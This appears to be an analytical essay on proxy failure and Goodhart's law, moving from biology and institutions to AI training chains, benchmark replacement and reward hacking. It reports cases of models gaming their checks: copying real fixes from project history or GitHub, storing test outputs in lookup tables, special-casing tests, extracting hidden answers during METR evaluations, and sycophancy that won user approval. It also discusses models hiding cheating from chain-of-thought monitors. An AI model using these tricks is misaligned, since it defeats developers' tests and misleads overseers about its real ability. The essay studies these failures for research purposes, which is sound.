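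A defender could also protect the theory by claiming, whenever a proxy keeps working, that some constraint must be responsible. Researchers can prevent this by naming the regulator, the goal and the expected constraints before they look at the outcome, and by comparing agents under strong and weak pressure. The study of Italian professors came close to such a test for one kind of hack, since it compared professors who had more to gain with those who had less.

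The psychologist Bruce Burns offers a test case. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall is then a proxy for frequency, the decision-making system is the regulator, and memory is the agent. This shortcut can mislead people, but it does not seem to get worse with use. John and colleagues can explain this. Memory gains nothing from making examples easier to recall, so one of their two conditions for pressure is missing.

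Burns's preferred explanation is that the regulator and agent have compatible goals. His other example, a rule that sorts heart attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions, could help test the two explanations. Suppose a hospital began to pay doctors for each patient the rule classified as high-risk. John and colleagues would expect pressure to distort the answers, even among doctors who want to save lives. If doctors' concern for patients kept the answers accurate, that would support Burns's explanation. But his explanation cannot cover every case, because an embryo has no goal in the ordinary sense to align with its mother's.

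The four terms are easy to apply loosely, which weakens the evidence from examples. Heather Browning and Walter Veit use them to describe animal welfare science, which long relied on signs of stress such as heart rate and hormone levels. They treat scientists, policymakers and people in the animal industry as the agents, and the surrounding social and economic institutions as the regulator. They argue plausibly that these measures led researchers to neglect animals' positive experiences. But stress was an incomplete measure of welfare from the start, and they do not show that rewarding low stress made it a worse one. They also do not expect an endless treadmill, because they think a few well-chosen measures will settle the problem.

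It is easier to find new examples of the theory than new predictions from it. Economists already knew that poor measures call for weaker incentives, and biologists had already suggested that signals inflate until other signals replace them. On addiction, John and colleagues offer a change of emphasis. They suggest that if addiction is a natural risk of using any neural signal of value to guide behavior, treating it as a brain disease may distract from changing people's surroundings.

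The theory's most distinctive prediction is that proxies fail more often where more causal routes lead to the proxy or the goal. An employer could test this by attaching the same bonus to jobs that differ mainly in how many ways a worker can raise the count that earns it. Until there are results of this kind from several fields, the theory explains why a bounty and a mating display can fail in similar ways, but not how much either will fail.

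### Settled or still moving?

John and colleagues offer no formal model of the shared mechanism, and they doubt that the usual method, solving for an equilibrium, is suited to modeling it.

An observer who assumes that a system has settled will take a poor measure's survival as evidence in its favour, as with a company's pay scheme. Biologists' conclusions about costly signals also often depend on which parts of the system they assume have settled.

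A researcher could in principle tell whether the company's measure is a temporary mistake or the best one available by following the company while conditions stay the same, but this might take too long to be practical in a slow market. With a dynamic model, the researcher doesn't have to choose between the two in advance, because the model can settle, cycle or escalate depending on the rates put into it.

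### An illustration with the Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution illustrates what a shared model might contain. Let g be how much of the goal an agent delivers, and let w be its growth relative to the average, so that w averages 1. Then

change in average g = Cov(w, g) + E(w × Δg)

The first term is the covariance between growth and the goal. It is positive if agents that grow more also tend to deliver more. The second term is the average change within agents, with more weight on those that grew.

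Suppose a funder gives two laboratories equal budgets, then divides the next budget between them in proportion to the number of papers each has published. The better laboratory produces 6 useful results per unit of money and the weaker one produces 4, so the average is 5. If the better laboratory published 10 papers and the weaker one 6, their values of w are 1.25 and 0.75.

| What happens | Selection between laboratories | Change within laboratories | Total change |
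|---|---|---|---|
| The better laboratory publishes more, and neither changes | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| The better laboratory publishes more, but both cut corners and lose 1 useful result | +0.25 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| The weaker laboratory publishes more (10 papers to 6), and neither changes | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

When both laboratories cut corners, the better one still scores higher on the proxy, but the pressure to publish has made both worse. When the weaker laboratory publishes more, the average falls because the funder is selecting on a misleading proxy, even though neither laboratory has changed how it works. Smaldino and McElreath's honest scientists are close to the second case. A funder who saw only a falling average could not tell whether to look for a better measure or put less weight on its current one.

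The division between selecting and hacking depends on what counts as an agent. When a Hanoi resident switched from killing rats to cutting off their tails, the change happened within an agent if the agents are residents, but it was selection between agents if the agents are methods of getting tails. An extra hormone gene in embryos also spreads by selection, so after the initial mutation most of its effect appears in the first term, as a weaker link between growth and health.

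The equation also leaves out a great deal. It follows from the arithmetic of averages, so it holds whether a signal stays honest or a proxy fails, and it cannot predict which will happen. It requires the goal to be expressed as a number, which Fernández-Dols thinks is impossible for many social goals. Most importantly, it takes the funder's rule as given, so it cannot describe a funder who notices the falling average and starts to read the papers. Without some response from the regulator, there is no treadmill. A second Price equation could track regulators that face selection themselves, such as peahens with different preferences. Describing a ministry that rewrites its funding formula would require a model of how the ministry learns and decides.

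### Later work

Other researchers have since formalised smaller parts of the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) both use a basic model with a goal, a proxy and a discrepancy between them, and study what happens to the goal at very high values of the proxy. That model has no regulator that replaces the proxy, so it cannot produce a treadmill.

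*against proxy* takes the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues but applies it to cases where maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. It uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to investigate when this happens, and notes that proxies can be useful when true values are too complicated to measure. The change of definition matters because a proxy can drift from its goal and still leave the regulator better off than it would be with no proxy. John and colleagues would call that a partial failure, but the outcome need not be bad.

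## How do stated principles become an AI system's behaviour through a chain of proxies?

Companies that train AI models also pass their aims down through a series of measures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar document called a constitution. Models learn from examples and scores, so developers have to convert these documents into both, and each conversion can lose some of the original meaning.

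In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A typical chain from the developer's aims to the trained model, or policy, has five links:

| Link | Regulator | Proxy | What the proxy can miss | Possible hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to written text | The company's leadership | The specification or constitution | Situations nobody foresaw | Writing rules that are easy to defend but not useful |
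| Text to rubric | The team that designs the training | A list of points to check | Faults that are not on the list | Covering every listed point in a very long answer |
| Rubric to judgement | The same team | Verdicts of human raters or a judge model | Errors the judge overlooks | Meeting half of a two-part requirement |
| Judgement to reward model | The process that trains the reward model | A predicted verdict | Answers unlike those the judge saw | Adding features that used to go with approval, such as length |
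| Reward model to policy | Reinforcement learning | The policy's score on training tasks | Behaviour in other situations | Exploiting a bug in a training task |

Some systems have a judge model score answers directly against a rubric, with no separate reward model. OpenAI combines scores from several sources.

This chain also differs from a company's in where the hacking happens. At Wells Fargo, bankers and district managers each responded to their own targets. In AI training, the policy at the bottom of the chain does most of the hacking, because it is the only part that the score rewards. But the policy can gain from an error at any link, since errors in the rubric, the judge and the reward model all affect its score.

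### From aims to a written text

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve changes. OpenAI has also asked about 1,000 people to review proposed rules, though it acknowledged that these pilot studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The Spec is therefore a compromise, and one of its three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". Its writers usually describe behaviour at most about three months ahead of what the models already do, so the limits of current training help shape the behaviour they set as a goal.

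Even carefully written rules can conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to look for situations where no answer could satisfy two rules of equal authority. The search produced 13 possible conflicts, of which the team confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments on some code and wants only the code back, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule says the assistant should leave alone whatever the user did not ask it to change, while another says the code it returns should run. Whoever grades the answer has to choose between the rules, so the grader's choice, rather than the text, shapes the behaviour.

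*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies more on judgement than on rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a model may learn the wrong lesson from following a rule where it does not fit. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. Broad principles cover more situations than rules do, but Askell and colleagues accept that they make behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. The text then leaves fewer gaps but the judge has more to interpret, which moves part of the difficulty down the chain.

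### From text to judgement

Human raters are slow and expensive. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published Constitutional AI, a method that replaced many raters with a model. As Anthropic described it in 2023, a model first learned to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles. In a second phase, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices trained the reward model. According to Anthropic, Claude now does more of this work, using the constitution to write conversations and responses for training and to rank possible responses.

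The judge and the policy can therefore come from the same family of models. If one version of Claude misreads a principle, the next version can learn the misreading from its rankings, and a related model that checks the result may make the same mistake. Errors at different links would then tend to add up, which is worse than if they were independent, when five links with correlations of 0.9 would give an overall correlation of 0.59.

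OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with a short rubric. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, may have scored highest because it is the most compliant, but it may also interpret the Model Spec the same way when it answers and when it grades.

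Guo and Wolfe checked the rubrics against sample answers that people had labelled. When the grader's verdict differed from the human label, they worked out whether the error lay in the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the label. They do not report how many errors came from each source, so their work does not show how much is lost at each link. *SpecEval* (2025) checks whether written specifications, the answers of 16 models and the verdicts of model judges are consistent. When they are not, the comparison alone does not show which one is wrong.

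Developers can also skip some of the scoring. In 2026, Anthropic reported good results from training on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a small set of chats in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct to zero in a test where the model faced such dilemmas itself and could use software tools to act on them. A model has less to hack when its training involves no score, but Anthropic still needs a test, which is another proxy, to decide whether the training worked.

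### Pushing on the score

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training pushes hard on a reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As a policy changed to please a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they instead generated many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed

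R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, R peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to zero when d is 4, even though the small model's score is still rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The experiment used a reward model in place of people, so these curves describe drift at only one link in the chain.

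*RubricArmor* (2026) reviews later remedies, including combining several reward models and leaving out a random subset of the rubric's points at each training step, so that the policy doesn't keep training on the same list. Developers can also retrain the reward model on the new policy's answers, which starts another round of training.

Judge models have a similar weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

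score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length or flattery. A policy can learn to exploit bias but not noise, because noise favours no particular kind of answer. On this account, hacking is a rise in the bias term during training.

Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers compare the training judge with a better one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family grades the policy's answers every 20 training steps, alongside the training judge. A constant gap between their scores can mean only that one judge is more lenient. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

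### An experiment on two links

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured error in both the rubric and the judge model that applied it. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge decided which points an answer met. A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then graded the same answers.

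To isolate the judge's errors, the team gave the panel the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the policy's newly credited points that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited points that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
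| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 83% of the points in the untrained model's medical answers, but training then favoured answers that the judge wrongly credited. The judge's most common error was to give credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

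To isolate the rubrics' errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

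About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% depended on an answer being correct or avoiding a fault. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine relevant facts and one point for making no errors. A short, accurate answer that mentions five of the facts scores 6 out of 10, while a long answer that mentions eight but makes a mistake scores 8.

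A better judge greatly reduced the loss in quality. Ratings of the answers' overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 after training with the strong judge. The strong judge still made mistakes, so the rubrics cannot account for all of the remaining loss.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and the panel may share blind spots with the judges it checked. They also did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem. The experiment starts with the rubrics, so it does not measure what a developer loses by turning a constitution into a list of points.

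Even a perfect score would not guarantee the intended behaviour. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the shortfall between the best possible model and the trained one into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a finite model cannot represent every possible behaviour. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the world. For example, a model trained to recognise insects from photographs may rely on the leaves behind them. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best solution. This error can be useful when the score is faulty. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak judge, the policy was better at step 200 than at step 450.

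### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure occurred later in the chain of proxies.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

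A small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings score them 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by 7.4 to 6.6, but if they count for 40%, the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.8.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of general behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers,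 and it released the update.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the results it looked at in the test. A policy that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later post, OpenAI also committed to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B tests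 look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try updates early.

This account comes from the company itself, which called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It published no figures for how much each change contributed, so the user ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

### What constrains the top?

The cascade claim requires a firm constraint at the top of the chain. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are customers who can leave for a competitor and governments that can restrict the company. Both act much less often than training updates the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, training went through more than 12,000 questions five times, and a policy can learn many hacks in that time before any customer leaves.

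The sycophancy episode is some evidence for the cascade, because OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days of completing its release. But sycophancy was easy to notice. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, medical answers became less accurate as they became more complete, and a patient might well prefer the more complete answers. Customers would be slow to punish that kind of failure, if they punished it at all.

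Customers can also push a company away from its published goals. The users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model, so a company that followed demand might have kept it. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but that is a promise, and competitors need not make it. Askell and colleagues write that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with "less commercial pressure", and that competition shapes Anthropic's own choices. As with the polluting factory, a market can keep a company's measures close to profit without keeping them close to its published goals.

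Developers repair the lower links, and the higher compliance scores that Guo and Wolfe report for newer models may partly reflect this. But those scores come from tests that OpenAI's staff wrote from the Model Spec, so they are evidence of management inside the company, which the market may or may not have encouraged. Customers see only the finished model, so nobody can tell from their complaints which link failed. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o before it had worked out what had gone wrong, but this also brought back any errors in that version.

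## Does AI training and testing run on a treadmill?

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it removed one policy but did not fix the scoring that had produced it. To fix the scoring, a developer has to change the measure and train again, and the new policy may then exploit flaws in the new measure. How long this continues depends partly on how many exploitable flaws remain after each fix.

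### Retraining the reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a policy against a fixed reward model eventually makes the policy's answers worse. One reason is that the reward model learned from the original model's answers, and training makes the policy's answers increasingly unlike those. Many developers therefore repeatedly collect new judgements of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy against the new reward model.

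Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether this solves the problem, postpones it or repeats it in new forms. They ran four rounds with small open models. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, a large reward model chose between the answers in place of human raters, a smaller reward model learned from those choices, and the policy trained against the smaller model.

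The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank from round to round. Heavy training pushed the large model's score for the policy below zero in the first round but left it positive in the fourth. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth in every version the team tried.

The best results came from keeping the judgements from all earlier rounds and starting each new policy from the original model. When a policy instead continued from the previous one, it could not recover from the hacks it had already learned, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. In nature, embryos inherit the extra hormone genes that helped their ancestors pass the mother's test. The best version of the experiment gave the regulator an advantage that a mother's body does not have, because each round erased what the agent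 had learned but kept the regulator's evidence.

The large reward model was correct by definition, so it had no errors for a policy to exploit. Human raters can be flattered or miss an error, and fresh judgements from the same raters would repeat those mistakes. The experiment therefore suggests that repeated feedback can largely correct a reward model that predicts raters' judgements poorly, but it does not suggest that feedback can correct mistakes in the judgements themselves.

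### Patching training environments

Developers often use software tests to score a model on coding tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how they usually build the training environment. They take a bug report and its fix from a public software project, restore a copy of the project to its state before the fix, and ask the model to repair the bug. Hidden tests then check the repair. If the copy includes the project's full history, it may also contain the real fix.

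Models have found these fixes. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on Django, a widely used web framework, used a standard command to display the real fix and then edited the faulty function. In other tasks, models copied working code from leftover duplicates of the project. The developers then removed the duplicates and the history that revealed the fixes.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that some fixes made in such a clean-up led to new hacks, or at least exposed them. The team trained a model in 147 environments, audited its behaviour every one to three days, and made 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code. Many of these fixes dealt with crashes or grading errors rather than hacks.

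In one environment, the team removed the part of each project's history that contained the fix. A later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions, agents had instead fetched the project or its fix from GitHub, the website that hosts it. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. About a third of the sessions accounted for roughly 87% of the reward, so training would strongly reinforce what agents did in them. Setting up a task often requires downloads, so the team could not always cut off the internet and wrote rules for which addresses an agent could reach.

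Zarov and colleagues say that closing one route often "displaced the hack". But they do not report how often agents used GitHub before the clean-up, so some may have been using it all along.

In another task, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. To catch agents that merely stored the right outputs, the environment tested each compiler on copies of the public test programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs and stored the outputs under a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. Its table of answers matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. The team then altered the programs more deeply, and the table failed on 98.6% of them.

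These cases are closer to a proxy treadmill than most of those from research metrics, because the same people recorded both the hacks and the responses. The record still doesn't show whether scores tracked coding ability better after the last repair. It does suggest that a regulator might end some rounds for good by having the environment generate new test programs every time, so that an agent can't store their outputs in advance. Blocking one website doesn't have the same effect, because other copies of the fix remain available.

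### Looking for hacks first

A developer can also search for hacks before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to attack training environments that its developers had already cleaned. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training. They repaired the environments and ran the attacker again. Some rounds of the treadmill then take place while no policy is learning from the exploits, but this method catches only the exploits that the attacker can find.

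A measure can become easier to hack because the agents have become more capable. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and asked AI models to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. An attack succeeded if the patch behaved differently from the real fix when he ran both. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%, although the tests had not changed.

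These rates overstate the danger in ordinary training. Rajan told the models to cheat and showed them the tests and the start of the real fix. Many of the models' patches also differed from the real fix only in cases the bug report did not mention. On about 22% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch differed in a case the report did mention. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong.

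Repairing tests can also do harm. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the real fix. A developer who adopted them without checking would replace a test that is too easy to pass with one that rejects correct work.

### A hundred rounds of patches

The longest series of exploits and fixes comes from a simulation. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 imaginary regulatory systems, many based on real rules with known loopholes. In one, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model learned to suggest "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a flight that stops at the real destination and skips the last leg. After each successful exploit, the simulation added a written rule against it and training continued.

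The team ran five of these systems for 100 rounds. Scores mostly peaked early, but the policy kept finding loopholes until the end. Later plans often repeated the same trick, reworded to comply better with the new rules. In a separate experiment, multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many of the known loopholes the policy eventually found.

This need not conflict with the shrinking gap that Wolf and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A policy can find more loopholes while gaining less from each. Wolf and colleagues also retrained the whole reward model, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the scoring rule fixed and banned each exploit. A plan that broke a ban earned nothing, so training kept rewarding new ways to exploit the same rule. I expect a treadmill wherever a regulator patches hacks one at a time without removing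 their cause. Liu and colleagues present their findings as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world harm, because AI models simulated the institutions and judged the results.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro

Developers also replace the public tests they use to compare finished models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 software projects, with hidden tests for each report. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes and that many task descriptions were vague. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

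A year later, leading models scored so highly on Verified that the company Scale AI released a harder test. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes this test, which uses more varied tasks and code that models had not yet been trained on.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

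A model can pass a test that requires a name the task description doesn't mention if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the real fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers use Pro instead.

It retracted that advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score between 66% and 73%, so the best model must have passed some broken tasks. This is partly because some tests accepted incomplete work. Lucky guesses and leaked answers might explain the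 rest.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench to Verified, 2024 | Faulty tests and vague tasks |
| Verified to Pro, 2025 | High scores, and concern about leaked answers |
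| OpenAI drops Verified, February 2026 | Faulty tests and leaked answers |
| Artificial Analysis drops Pro | Gaming |
| OpenAI stops recommending Pro, July 2026 | Faulty tasks |

This succession is a treadmill in John and colleagues' sense only if gaming drives it. A teacher whose pupils have mastered addition needs a harder exam, but the old exam still worked, since scores rose with ability. A test that rejects correct answers is a poor measure from the start. Leaked answers raise scores without raising ability, but they can enter a model's training data by accident, since the tasks come from public projects. This would count as gaming if developers let the answers in because high scores helped them, but OpenAI's audits do not show that they did.

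As with research metrics, most of the replacements therefore had other causes. High scores on Verified probably reflected both real progress and leaked answers, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed to the rise.

A model may also learn gaming during training. A public test does not normally train the model that takes it, so copying a fix during the test earns the model no reward. But if copying earned rewards in training, the model may also copy when it is tested. A developer that removes those rewards from its training environments may therefore make its test scores more reliable too.

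Pro's maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Real ability and gaming can be hard to separate even in a single test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

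| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same results can produce such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheated tasks are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the way cheating is counted can determine whether tasks of this length are within the model's reach.

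None of the three methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting every cheat as a success assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

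METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which works only if METR can detect the cheating. Penalising a model for what a monitor sees can teach the model to hide it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI has not always kept to this practice. In some training runs, its graders saw the chain of thought by mistake. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

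If later models show much less cheating, they may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR says an evaluator could not tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

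## What do the dynamic patterns add to the four Goodhart types?

In Manheim and Garrabrant's existing classification, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is adversarial Goodhart, because the model acted in a way that made METR's measure fail. If one of the four types fits every such case, what do treadmills and cascades add?

John and colleagues compare the two accounts in an appendix and treat the four types as mechanisms behind the pressure on a proxy rather than as a rival theory. They also draw less sharp distinctions between the types. Extremal Goodhart is arguably regressional Goodhart for nonlinear relationships. Adversarial Goodhart is a special case of causal Goodhart in which it is easier to see the regulator and the agent as having different goals.

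The appendix shows that the four types fit within the theory, but not what the theory adds to them. Each type links one proxy to one goal and gives one reason why they diverge. A treadmill also includes the regulator's response and how long that response takes. A cascade includes several levels, so the level at which someone checks the proxy matters.

### A coding agent in three rounds

Suppose a developer wants a model that can fix bugs, and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. A few wrong fixes will pass by luck, so the reward partly reflects luck from the start, which is regressional Goodhart. The table shows what might happen next. Every hack in it has occurred, though in different teams' projects.

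| Round | What the developer uses | What the model does | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests the model can read | Writes code that recognises the test cases | Extremal or adversarial |
| 2 | Hidden tests | Copies the real fix from the project's history | Adversarial |
| 3 | Hidden tests, with the history removed | Downloads the real fix from the internet | Adversarial |

The first hack is called special-casing. In one open model's training data, Rajan found a fix that skipped the exact item the test checked. Another recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. Programmers rarely write such code, so passing the test is decent evidence that an ordinary fix works. The failure is extremal if training merely pushes the model out of that ordinary range, and adversarial if the model has worked out what the tests check and is aiming at them. In 2022, *Scaling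 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its results because the models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. It warned that its curves might break down once models could.

The same label correctly describes rounds 2 and 3. But a developer deciding whether to pay for another repair needs information that a single failure can't provide: what the last repair cost, whether a pass became better evidence of skill afterwards, and how soon the next hack arrived.

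All three rounds also take place at one level, the tests. A cascade depends on whether anything above the tests gives the developer a reason to improve them. Customers might complain about code from a model that learned to special-case the tests. A model that learned to copy fixes is harder to catch, because the copied code works. Customers would notice only when they gave the model a bug that nobody had fixed before.

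### The case for doing without them

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that a treadmill is just adversarial Goodhart repeated, not a new kind of failure, and that a failing chain is just several ordinary failures combined. If the errors are independent, we can already calculate how much the chain loses by multiplying the correlations of its links.

The regulator's response isn't new either. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant already divide adversarial Goodhart into subtypes according to how the regulator and the agent behave. The four types are also more useful than the dynamic patterns to an engineer with a broken test. Calling the problem a "treadmill" suggests no particular repair, whereas knowing whether a model is exploiting noise or reading the answers does.

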